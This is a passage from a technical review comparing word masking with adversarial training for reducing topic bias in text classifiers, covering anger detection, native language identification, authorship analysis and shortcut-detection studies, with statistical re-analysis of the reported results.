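Mowery collected posts from December 2019 to November 2021 in two steps. The first search found posts with pandemic-specific terms, such as "coronavirus". A program then split these posts into sentences, and a second, broader search kept the sentences that mentioned a subtopic, such as "vaccine" or "CDC". Neither search used words that express emotion. Many researchers search for such words, or for emojis and hashtags, to find more emotional sentences to annotate, but this favours overt expressions of emotion and can add other biases.

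Anger was fairly scarce, appearing in 3,477 of the 20,043 annotated sentences. Of all the sentences, 263 (1.3 per cent) were bias-prone. One bias-prone sentence given in Mowery's 2021 study reports that most people in one place were not wearing masks. The writer may be angry about this or just observing it.

The training set contained 60 per cent of the sentences, and the development and test sets contained 20 per cent each. Deleting calm sentences to balance the training set reduced it from 12,025 sentences to 4,172. The 4,009 test sentences kept their natural proportions of angry and calm sentences, so about 695 of them were probably angry.

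To build the masking list, an annotator went through the 10,000 most frequent tokens and marked 373 as expressions of sentiment and 1,029 as belonging to topics that people discuss angrily. Masking replaced the 1,029 topic tokens with "it" at test time.

### Training against topics

The encoder was a version of RoBERTa adapted to tweets. It produces a vector for each token, and a pooling layer combined these into one sentence vector by keeping the largest number in each position. Half of the classifiers also had a recurrent layer that processed the token vectors in order before pooling. The anger predictor and the adversary were both small networks that took the sentence vector as input.

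Each training round first updated the encoder and the anger predictor on sentences labelled for anger, then updated the adversary on sentences labelled for topic, and finally updated the encoder on the same topic sentences with their labels swapped.

The adversary's labels came from BERTopic and recorded only whether a sentence had a recognisable topic. A sentence counted as having one if its best topic score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above both 0.25 and its score for the miscellaneous topic.

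Mowery needed 2,086 sentences with a recognisable topic and wanted most of them to come from topics that make people angry. For each topic t, let |t| be its number of sentences and P_t the Wilson lower bound, as in the 2021 method, for the share that are angry. The topic's cautious count of angry sentences is

n_t = P_t × |t|

and the number of sentences to draw from it is 2,086 × n_t / Σn, where the sum covers all the recognisable topics.

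Suppose there are only two topics. One has 1,000 sentences about mandates, 400 of them angry, and the other has 2,000 sentences about symptoms, 200 of them angry. The lower bounds on the proportions of angry sentences are 0.370 and 0.087, so the counts are 370 and 175. Mandates would supply 68 per cent of the sample, although they make up only a third of the sentences.

This sampling affects what the adversary can learn. If the sentences with a topic are angrier than those without one, anger helps predict the topic label, and training pushes the encoder to discard signs of anger. In Mowery's 2021 data, 26 per cent of the sentences without a topic were angry, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. Drawing more sentences from the angry topics may therefore have made the two halves more alike, but the 2022 study does not report the share of angry sentences in each half.

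### The eight results

Mowery tested every combination of ordinary or adversarial training, masked or unmasked test sentences, and an encoder with or without the recurrent layer:

| Training | Recurrent layer | Test sentences masked | F1 | Accuracy on bias-prone sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | Yes | No | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial | No | No | 0.59 | 0.67 |
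| Adversarial | Yes | No | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary | No | Yes | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial | No | Yes | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | Yes | Yes | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Each figure is an average over the third to ninth passes through the training data. The figures for models without the recurrent layer are also averaged over five training runs.

The ordinary classifier mistook about two thirds of the bias-prone sentences for angry ones. Adversarial training roughly halved these errors, while masking removed only about a seventh of them, or a sixth with the recurrent layer.

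The result fits Mowery's expectation that a network can take account of context and indirectly linked words. The method rests on the premise that a word in context seldom has both a topical and an emotional meaning. If so, information that helps predict the topic should rarely be needed to predict anger. Mowery acknowledges exceptions. References to death usually accompany both violent topics and negative sentiment, but in a discussion of murder mysteries they may be part of a compliment.

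The results for the two methods combined are harder to explain. Masking lowered the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy on bias-prone sentences from 0.67 to 0.57, or from 0.60 to 0.54 with the recurrent layer. Mowery suggests that this classifier had already stopped relying on the obvious bias-prone words, so masking them had little effect. That would explain why masking did not help, but it does not explain the drop in accuracy, because replacing words the classifier ignored should have made no difference.

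Since none of these sentences is angry, the drop means that inserting "it" made the classifier answer "angry" more often. The placeholder itself may have caused this. If "governor", "vaccine", "mandate" and "hospital" are all on the list, "The governor's vaccine mandate covers hospital staff" becomes "The it's it it covers it staff", which is unlike anything in the training data. Alternatively, adversarial training may have taught the encoder to treat topic words as a sign of calm, which can happen because swapped labels may leave the topic in the vector in another form. Masking would then remove the words that were keeping the anger score down. Masking the same number of unlisted words would help separate these explanations by showing how much harm the placeholder does by itself.

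### What was ideal about the masking

Mowery calls this masking idealised because a person chose the words instead of an algorithm. That removes one kind of error, since the list should not contain insults that an algorithm has mistaken for topic words. But it leaves several other weaknesses:

- The list still takes no account of context and cannot cover a phrase without masking its words everywhere. Mowery suggested masking sequences of tokens in 2021 but did not try it in this experiment.
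- It stops at the 10,000 most frequent tokens. A rare drug name or a misspelt slogan stays in the text.
- The annotator judged whether a word belonged to a topic that people discuss angrily, which is not the same as whether it affected this particular classifier.
- A perfect list would still have needed a placeholder, and Mowery tried only "it".

The list came from one annotator, so there is no measure of how much a second annotator would have agreed. Ramponi and Tonelli's two annotators disagreed about some words even on a much shorter list.

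Masking has also produced larger gains on this measure. In Mowery's 2021 study, masking with an automatic list raised accuracy on bias-prone sentences from about 41 to about 81 per cent. The hand-made list, which ought to have been better, raised it by only 9 to 12 points, though the sentences and classifiers were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. The automatic list also made the classifier underestimate anger in most topics. A method can evidently score well on bias-prone sentences by underestimating anger in general, and adversarial training may have done the same.

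### Fewer mistakes, or fewer answers of "angry"

Ravuru and Srivastava found a trade-off of this sort in toxicity detection. For each of the eight identity groups they examined, one of their corrected classifiers was more accurate than the alternative on harmless comments about the group but less accurate on toxic ones. A test using only harmless comments would have missed the loss in accuracy.

Mowery also reports F1 on the whole test set. The adversarially trained classifiers scored about the same as the ordinary ones, which rules out the extreme case of a classifier that never predicts "angry". But F1 can stay level while recall falls if precision rises enough to make up for it.

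A classifier trained on data in which half the sentences are angry tends to have similar error rates on angry and calm sentences. If that holds for the ordinary classifier, its F1 of 0.61 on 4,009 sentences, 695 of them angry, means that it caught roughly 82 per cent of the angry sentences and wrongly flagged roughly 18 per cent of the calm ones. A further assumption is that the scores of angry, calm and bias-prone sentences follow three bell curves of equal width. To match the results, 33 per cent of the bias-prone sentences must score below the cut-off for "angry".

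If the classifier stays the same but the cut-off is raised until 67 per cent of the bias-prone sentences fall below it, the classifier catches only 51 per cent of the angry sentences. But it flags fewer than 4 per cent of the calm ones, and F1 is still 0.61. Under these assumptions, raising the cut-off alone would match the accuracy that adversarial training achieved, without lowering F1.

The same calculation gives the F1 that the ordinary classifier would have if a higher cut-off gave it the same accuracy on bias-prone sentences as each of the other methods:

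| Method | Recurrent layer | Accuracy on bias-prone sentences | F1, measured | F1, ordinary classifier with higher cut-off (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | No | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Masking | Yes | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial training | No | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Both | No | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Both | Yes | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

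Adversarial training performs about as well as a higher cut-off, which is the simplest remedy available, and masking performs worse. So masking may well have lost to adversarial training in this experiment without either method improving on a higher cut-off.

The calculation would favour adversarial training if the ordinary classifier caught only 70 per cent of the angry sentences, with the same F1. Raising its cut-off far enough would then lower F1 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 for adversarial training. Mowery does not state whether F1 refers to anger alone or is the average for the two labels, as it was in 2021. If it is the average, the higher cut-off would raise it from 0.61 to about 0.65, which would further weaken the case for adversarial training.

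Precision and recall would settle much of this, but the study reports neither. It would be fairer to adjust the cut-offs so that every classifier flags the same number of test sentences, then count how many of those are bias-prone.

### 263 sentences or about 53

According to the results table, Mowery measured accuracy on 263 bias-prone sentences. But the whole annotated collection contains 263 such sentences, and the test set is only a fifth of the collection. A random fifth would contain about 53 of them.

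Either the table gives the wrong number, or the accuracy figures include sentences from the training and development sets. In the second case, about 158 of the 263 sentences would have started in the training set. Roughly one in five calm sentences remained there after the deletion, so the classifiers would have seen about 33 of the 263 with the correct label during training. This would raise every method's accuracy and would not obviously favour one of them.

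The number matters more for how certain the results are. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n sentences is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy of 0.33 or 0.67, this is 0.029 with 263 sentences and 0.065 with 53. These are the differences between the methods without the recurrent layer, with standard errors that treat the two accuracies as independent:

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Standard error, 263 sentences | Standard error, 53 sentences |
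|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and masking | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| Masking and no correction | 0.09 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| Adversarial training with and without masking | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.094 |

The test used only 53 sentences, but adversarial training beat masking by 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The other two differences are only about one standard error each. Masking may have had no effect on the ordinary classifier, and its apparent harm to the adversarially trained one may also be chance. Both differences appear again with the recurrent layer, but on the same sentences, so this is weaker support than a new sample would give.

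The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because all the classifiers were tested on the same sentences and would tend to misclassify the same ones. Averaging over training runs and passes through the data evens out random differences between networks, but a small set of sentences may still be unrepresentative.

### The missing controls

Mowery did not measure leakage or report the adversary's final accuracy, so it is not known whether adversarial training removed the topic. The improvement may have had another cause. For example, the extra updates might have weakened the signs of anger in the vector along with the signs of the topic.

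One way to check would be to repeat the training with random topic labels. If accuracy on bias-prone sentences rose just as much, removing the topic could not explain the gain.

The comparison also included training for only one of the methods. Adversarial training adjusted the encoder over several passes through the data, while the ordinary classifier was not exposed to the placeholder until the test. The experiment did not include a classifier trained on masked sentences, and nobody adjusted the cut-off after masking, as the procedure of Ghili and colleagues requires. It therefore shows that adversarial training beat masking without retraining. Retraining on masked text could change the result in either direction.

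Mowery did not tune the adversarial training much either. Mowery gave the topic loss the same weight as the anger loss in every experiment and left the search for a better weight to future research.

### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or reused its method. Wegge and Klinger compared word removal with gradient reversal in 2023 without citing Mowery, and they described their work as the first study of topics as unwanted influences in emotion analysis.

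Their study is still the closest independent test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, replaced the ten most typical words of each topic with "...", and averaged three runs. Across the five collections labelled for emotion, F1 on unseen topics averaged 62 with no correction, 57 with those words replaced and 58 with gradient reversal, so neither method was clearly better overall.

They also trained classifiers to recognise appraisals, which are a person's judgements about an event, such as whether it was pleasant or under their control. Here masking had the advantage:

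| Texts | No correction | Topic words replaced | Gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| enISEAR (personal experiences) | 70 | 56 | 54 |
| crowd-enVENT (personal experiences) | 63 | 61 | 44 |
| APPReddit (Reddit posts) | 66 | 56 | 56 |

(F1 on unseen topics, multiplied by 100.)

Both methods made results worse, and on crowd-enVENT gradient reversal was far more harmful. Wegge and Klinger think this is because a reader has to infer an appraisal from the event, so the topic is part of the evidence. Gradient reversal did harm even with a λ of only 0.1, which they chose because larger values reduced performance on every collection. Mowery's premise that topical and emotional meanings rarely overlap may hold for anger but not for a closely related label.

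In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), Ming, Menke and colleagues tested masking, adversarial training and the two together on a much larger scale. Their classifier reads information about a medical article, including its abstract, and predicts the type of study, such as a randomized trial or a case report. The disease or drug being studied should usually not affect the prediction. They used 166,192 articles and set aside a fifth of them for testing.

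In half of the training articles, a program replaced the names of diseases, drugs, genes, body parts, places and bodily processes with markers for their type. The adversary predicted 53 common subject headings, such as "Cardiovascular Diseases", and gradient reversal trained the encoder to hide them. Ming and colleagues tested each classifier on the original articles and on altered versions. To make the altered versions, a program replaced every name with another of the same type, so that "colorectal cancer" might become a cancer of the bladder, and deleted, inserted or moved words at random.

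| Training | F1, original articles | F1, altered articles | Correct labels lost after alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4 |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3 |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9 |

(F1 is micro-averaged, which means that it pools the decisions for all 61 labels.)

Masking provided nearly all of the improvement on the altered articles, the reverse of Mowery's result. But the test favoured masking, because the alterations replaced the same kinds of names that masking had hidden, and the same program found the names in both cases. The adversary was trained on broad subject headings, which were less directly related to the test.

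Combining the methods produced a gain of 0.003 over masking alone, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, so the gain may not be real. There was no sign of the loss that Mowery found. One likely reason is that Ming and colleagues used the markers only in training and left names in the test articles, so their classifiers were never tested on unfamiliar placeholders. Adding the adversary increased the training time from about 11 to about 20 hours.

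The combined method also made the kind of mistake that Mowery had warned about. The encoder learned to hide 53 subject headings, including "Animals", even though one of the labels was "Veterinary Randomized Controlled Trials". For a randomized trial on pigs, the ordinary classifier gave this label a probability of 0.559, and the combined method gave it 0.495, just too low to assign it.

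## What changes when the classifier is retrained on masked text

Mowery did not test retraining on masked text. Three years earlier, Kumar and colleagues had tested masking both with retraining and at test time only, and compared it with two kinds of adversarial training. Retraining recovered some of the accuracy lost to masking, and the retrained classifier ranked between the two adversarially trained ones.

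### Ten native languages on Reddit

The classifier predicted which of ten native languages a Reddit user spoke: English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Dutch, Polish, Romanian, Spanish or Swedish. Kumar and colleagues dropped posts of fewer than 50 words and balanced the languages, which left about 260,000 posts for training. They tested on about 32,000 more posts from the same Europe-related forums and on another 32,000 from unrelated forums.

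People's native language often shows in their English, for example in an odd preposition or a missing "the". But people on a forum about Europe also tend to write about their own country, and a classifier can learn a country's name much more easily than a pattern of prepositions.

### The log odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior

Kumar and colleagues ranked the words using a method that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) devised in *Fightin' Words* to compare speeches by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate. The method addresses a problem with raw log odds ratios, which are most extreme for the rarest words. For example, a word that one group used three times and the other never used has an infinite ratio.

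The method adds imaginary occurrences of every word to both groups, in proportion to how common the word is in general. These make up the Dirichlet prior. Suppose a word occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words of one group and y₂ times among the n₂ words of the other. If the prior adds α occurrences of this word and α₀ occurrences of all words together, the log odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y₁ + α)/(n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α)/(n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

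Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ/√(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α))

Unlike the log odds ratio for "mandate", which counted sentences, this one counts every occurrence of a word. As an example, take a million words by Swedish speakers and nine million by everyone else, with a prior of 100,000 words:

| Word | Uses by Swedish speakers | Uses by others | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
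| "stockholm" | 400 | 100 | 3.46 | 31.6 |
| "lagom" (Swedish for "just enough") | 3 | 0 | 6.73 | 1.2 |
| "the" | 50,000 | 441,000 | 0.02 | 4.3 |

"Lagom" has the largest ratio, but three occurrences are weak evidence, so its z-score is low. "The" has a z-score well above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the two groups use it at almost the same rate. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking doesn't provide a cutoff between important and unimportant words. To choose a list, they recommend using a Laplace prior instead, which sets most of the differences to exactly zero.

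Kumar and colleagues instead tried masking the top 20, 50, 100 or 200 words. They ranked the words separately for each language, so the shortest list may contain up to 200 words in all, although they also describe it as "only 20 words". Some high-ranking words were not topical, such as "also" for German and "imho" (in my humble opinion) for Polish. "Also" may be a real trace of German, where it means "so", in which case masking it would remove evidence the classifier should use.

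### Masking with and without retraining

These are the percentages of posts that each classifier labelled correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent:

| Classifier | Europe-related forums | Unrelated forums |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary, top 20 words masked at test time | 32.8 | 21.0 |
| Retrained with top 20 words masked | 38.7 | 21.9 |
| Gradient reversal | 22.5 | 15.7 |
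| Alternating training with a pool of adversaries | 48.8 | 22.9 |

Test-time masking lowered the ordinary classifier's score by 19.7 points on the Europe-related forums, and retraining recovered 5.9 of them. On the unrelated forums, masking lowered the score by 4.7 points and retraining recovered only 0.9.

Retraining can help the classifier adapt to the mask symbol and rely more on the words that remain. Those words may be traces of the writer's native language or other topical clues, as "governor" was when "mandate" disappeared from the training data. The small gain on unrelated forums suggests that much of the recovery came from clues that were useful mainly on forums about Europe. When Kumar and colleagues masked the top 50 words and retrained, "eu" and "uk" were among the words that received the most attention from the network, along with contractions such as "'re" and "'ve".

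Masking beat gradient reversal by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because the adversary had to predict a set of topic proportions for each post. Kumar and colleagues found gradient reversal unstable with such a target, though it has worked with simple categories. Wegge and Klinger gave their adversary a single topic to predict for each text, and gradient reversal did much less damage. On familiar topics, average F1 for emotions fell from 66 to 62 with gradient reversal and to 64 with topic words removed.

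### Giving every classifier the same masked text

Alternating training beat retrained masking by 10.1 points on the Europe-related forums, but the two classifiers did not read the same text. One could still see the country names. Kumar and colleagues also tested the alternating classifier on masked posts, without retraining it, which allows a more even comparison:

| Words masked | Europe-related: ordinary | Europe-related: retrained | Europe-related: alternating | Unrelated: ordinary | Unrelated: retrained | Unrelated: alternating |
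|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 32.8 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Top 50 | 31.6 | 36.4 | 36.2 | 20.4 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| Top 100 | 30.1 | 35.8 | 33.5 | 19.7 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Top 200 | 28.5 | 34.7 | 31.9 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

The alternating classifier no longer led the ordinary classifier when the top 20 words were hidden, and it was 2.8 points behind when the top 200 were hidden. It had probably kept using country names, though less than the ordinary classifier did. Its score fell by 10.1 points when the top 20 words were hidden, about half as much as the ordinary classifier's.

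The comparison still puts the alternating classifier at a slight disadvantage, because it was trained without the mask symbol. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (Wang, Aggazzotti et al., 2023) describes the general problem. If a classifier is trained or tested on masked text, but not both, and its accuracy falls, the cause may be the missing words or the mismatch between training and test. If accuracy holds up, the mismatch doesn't matter.

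As a rough estimate, suppose the unfamiliar symbol accounted for 5.9 points of the alternating classifier's drop, the same amount that retraining recovered for the ordinary classifier. The hidden words would then account for the other 4.2 points. That is less than half of the alternating classifier's original lead over retrained masking, so the rest of the lead could come from learning style better. Training an alternating classifier on masked posts would settle the question, but Kumar and colleagues did not do this. They could also have reduced the effect of the unfamiliar symbol by using "UNK" as the mask, since the network had already learned it as a stand-in for rare words.

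Their saliency maps are further evidence that the alternating classifier still used country names. A saliency map measures how strongly the predicted probability responds to a small change in each word's vector. The words with the highest average saliency over the test posts included "the", "of" and "to", but also "greece", "romania", "france" and "finland". A list based on the network's attention weights contained only function words and punctuation, so attention alone would have made the classifier seem less reliant on country names than it was.

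### Why the ordinary classifier did best on unrelated forums

None of the remedies improved accuracy on the unrelated forums. The ordinary classifier got 25.7 per cent of those posts right, compared with 22.9 per cent for alternating training and 21.9 per cent for retrained masking.

One reason is that Swedes also mention Sweden on other forums, if less often, so a classifier still gains some accuracy there by linking country names to native languages. The drop from 25.7 to 21.0 per cent when the top words were masked is consistent with this. Testing on a new source shows whether a shortcut still works, but not whether the classifier has learned the writer's style.

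Kumar and colleagues had a better test of style in TOEFL17, a collection of English essays by applicants to American universities. The writers had eleven native languages and responded to eight assigned prompts, so they had less freedom to write about their own countries. The researchers left out one prompt at a time, trained on the other seven and tested on both:

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | New prompt |
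|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 58.3 |
| Logistic regression on style features | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Alternating, with topics from a topic model | 59.1 | 50.1 |
| Alternating, with topics from log odds ratios | 61.9 | 60.4 |

On the essays, the best adversarial classifier gained 2.1 points on new prompts and lost almost nothing on familiar ones. But the same training procedure did worse than no correction when its topic labels came from a standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation. The choice of labels changed the result on new prompts by 10.3 points, much more than the gain over the ordinary classifier. Kumar and colleagues did not report results for masking on the essays, so it is unknown whether hiding the top words would have helped as much.

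### Reversing the giveaway

In a stricter test, the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, ran such a test on fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing books, films and series. In each experiment, a classifier had to tell two authors apart. One author had 600 training passages about one fictional world and 10 about another, and the other author had the reverse. The researchers then tested the classifier on passages with the usual pairing of author and world, and on passages with the worlds swapped.

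The masking method replaced uncommon words with asterisks, then trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on counts of three-character sequences. The adversarial method used gradient reversal on a recurrent network.

| Method | Usual pairing (%) | Swapped pairing (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, no masking | 99.3 | 83.9 | 15.4 |
| Simple classifier, one asterisk per masked word | 98.1 | 94.5 | 3.6 |
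| Simple classifier, one asterisk per masked character | 98.0 | 94.1 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial training, better of two networks | 90.8 | 86.9 | 3.9 |

Bischoff and colleagues conclude that both approaches work equally well because the drops are similar. However, masking was 7.6 points more accurate on swapped passages. Some of that difference may come from the classifiers, since neural networks usually need more training data than simple classifiers.

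The adversarial network's small drop is also hard to attribute to the adversary. The network received only the 2,001 most common English words and some punctuation marks, with one symbol standing for everything else, so in effect it was trained and tested on masked text too. The researchers did not report how the same network performed on swapped passages without an adversary, so masking may be the main reason the drop was small.

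Masking also worked when each author in the training data had written about only one world. Adversarial training could not work in this case because the author and world labels matched exactly, and an encoder cannot keep information about one while discarding information about the other. The masked classifier got 89.2 per cent of the swapped passages right, compared with 67.4 per cent without masking. It could do this because the list of common words came from outside the training data.

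### Misleading clues for large language models

In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on large language models, which they prompted instead of training. They used 440 English essays by native speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. They added a name and address from the wrong country to some essays and a stereotype to others, such as a remark about drinking espresso at the bar and avoiding cappuccino in the afternoon. In the prompt, they instructed the model to ignore such clues.

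They compared this with two remedies. In the first, a program replaced the names of people, places and organizations with "REDACTED", which is a form of test-time masking. In the second, three copies of the model examined grammar, vocabulary and idioms separately, and a fourth chose the language from their reports without seeing the essay. These are the macro-averaged F1 scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

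| Essay | Prompt only | Names redacted | Decision from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| Misleading name and address | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| Misleading stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

Redaction worked almost perfectly against names and addresses, and the model needed no retraining to handle the placeholder. It was useless against stereotypes, because a sentence about espresso contains no name to redact. The reports protected the model against both kinds of clue, but lowered F1 by almost 23 points on unchanged essays. Uluslu and colleagues think the original score of 96.5 overstated the model's ability, since real essays contain cultural clues too. The reports themselves may also have contributed to the loss, because an essay with few mistakes gives the final model little evidence.

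Researchers still mask names when predicting a writer's native language. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) masks places, nationalities, personal names and non-English words before GPT-4o or Qwen3.6-Plus makes the prediction.

### Masks that appear only in training

The mismatch that complicates the Reddit results also occurs in the opposite direction, with training-only masking. Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, tested several masks of this kind. Their network produces similar vectors for texts by the same author. They measured how often an author's other text ranked among the eight closest matches:

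| Words masked in training | Familiar sources (%) | New sources (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 14.6 |
| Everything except common function words | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| Proper nouns | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| A changing random selection of less common tokens | 24.7 | 16.2 |

Both fixed masks did worse than no mask, even on new sources, where removing topical words should have helped most. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between masked training text and unmasked test text. Random masking avoids much of this mismatch because it leaves every word unmasked some of the time. It also gives the network many versions of each text, so the improvement may not come entirely from reduced reliance on topics. Kim and colleagues did not test the fixed masks on masked text, which would have shown how much of the drop in performance was due to the mismatch.

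Wang and colleagues had found much smaller effects with a similar design. They trained networks on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews or fan fiction, masking either all nouns, or all main verbs, adjectives and adverbs as well. The second mask hid nearly half of the training text. Accuracy on unmasked text changed only slightly in most cases, and sometimes improved. Wang and colleagues compared groups of 16 comments, reviews or paragraphs, while Kim and colleagues compared single documents. More text from each author may let a network rely on weaker clues.

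The effect of masking may also depend on the type of classifier. In the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, updated to cover work up to September 2026), Wang finds that masking tends to help simple classifiers based on word or character counts when the topic changes. In one set of newspaper articles, masking proper nouns raised a character-based model's accuracy on new topics from 70.4 to 80.3 per cent, while masking common nouns left it almost unchanged. For neural networks that learn a vector for each author's style, fixed masks usually reduced accuracy. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) masks content words for its non-neural methods but gives the neural ones the original text, to avoid disrupting the word vectors they have learned.

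Wang cautions that these studies also differed in their tasks and in which words they masked, so the type of classifier may not be the cause. Testing the same masks on both types would show whether it is. There is even less evidence on adversarial training for identifying authors. A targeted search in September 2026 found no application besides the fan fiction experiment.

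## Whether a word list can name the tokens that matter

The word list limits how well masking can work, and even a list everyone accepts can fail. It may include words the classifier never relied on and omit words it did, or it may mask a group's name while the rest of the text still reveals the group.

### Correlated patterns that a classifier may not use

Most lists start from a score such as PMI or the log odds ratio, which describes the training data and not the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to find out which correlations a particular classifier uses. For language inference, it works like this:

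1. GPT-4o reads unlabelled sentence pairs in batches of 40 and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. A program removes duplicates and faulty code, then tests how strongly each pattern is linked to each label. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test, first on 70 per cent of a sample of 5,000 pairs and then on the other 30 per cent.
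3. The program ranks the remaining patterns by odds ratio, by how common they are and by how well they predict the label, and keeps the top ten.
4. GPT-4o rewrites sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
5. The classifier reads both versions. It counts as using the pattern if removal lowers the probability of the linked label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

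On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and one full run cost less than $10. These are six of the final ten:

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change for BERT (points) | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
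| Hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Words like "all" and "never" in both sentences, but negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

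The pattern with the highest odds ratio, in the last row, failed the test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is reasonable, but this pattern is poor evidence for it. Removing the pattern changed BERT's output more than removing the one in the fourth row, which passed. The main difference is that the last row's test had only 27 edited pairs. With 78 pairs and the same standardized effect, the t-statistic would have been about 2.8 instead of 1.6, which is enough to pass. Both classifiers had also predicted "contradiction" too often on pairs that contained the pattern but had another label. A safer conclusion is that nobody has shown that the classifiers use this pattern.

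The difference between the two classifiers is better evidence. On the same 78 edits, the t-statistic for the pattern in the fourth row was −3.13 for BERT and −0.11 for RoBERTa. A list computed from the training data would be the same for both classifiers, so it would be wrong for at least one.

The count of nine patterns for BERT probably overstates how many separate shortcuts it has. Three of the nine are versions of word overlap, and an edit often removes several patterns together. In one example about temples in Nepal, a single rewrite removed four of the ten patterns. A human reviewer also found that the correct label had shifted slightly in 5 of 50 edited pairs, for instance when "never" became "rarely". A classifier without shortcuts would also respond to such a shift.

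Nine of these ten patterns cannot go on a mask list because they compare the two sentences or measure their length. The other is a list of negation words, and masking "not" would often hide the contradiction itself. Ravuru and Srivastava found much the same when they applied the first three steps to RewardBench 2, a collection of better and worse chatbot answers. In its Focus part, nine of the ten strongest patterns did not depend on particular words. For example, answers with more than 300 words were more often the worse ones.

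### Why no sentiment word counted as a shortcut

Sentiment analysis gave a very different result when Ravuru and Srivastava ran the whole procedure on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The top ten patterns for each consisted almost entirely of words such as "superb", "awful" and "stupid", and the average odds ratio was about 5. Thirteen of the 20 patterns occurred often enough for the editing test. By the test's criterion, BERT used none of them, and removing one changed its output by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB.

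They consider this the correct result, because sentiment words express the label and so are not shortcuts. But they also describe these words as correlations that the model has learned to ignore. The test can't show that, because its edits have to preserve the label. A negative review must still be negative after "awful" is removed.

The logistic regression in the worked example has a starting score of −1.97 and gives "disgusting" a weight of 3.62, so "This timetable is disgusting" has an 84 per cent probability of anger. If "revolting" has the same weight, changing "disgusting" to "revolting" leaves the probability at 84 per cent. A test based on this change would wrongly indicate that the classifier doesn't use "disgusting", even though deleting the word would lower the probability to 12 per cent.

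The test gave the opposite result for insults. One of the ten patterns in CivilComments, a large set of website comments labelled for toxicity, was the presence of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing these words lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, more than for any other pattern, so they counted as a shortcut, even though "idiot" expresses toxicity as directly as "awful" expresses a bad opinion of a film.

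The difference is likely because a negative review usually contains other negative words, while a comment that has lost its insult may be hostile only in ways that BERT doesn't recognize. Bad edits are unlikely to explain it, since a reviewer agreed that the original label still fit 49 of 50 edited comments. The editing test therefore measures whether a classifier still labels text correctly when a pattern is removed and the meaning stays the same, not whether the pattern is legitimate evidence. A mask list built from its results would hide "idiot" from a toxicity classifier unless a person took the word off the list.

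### Ten insults and no identity groups

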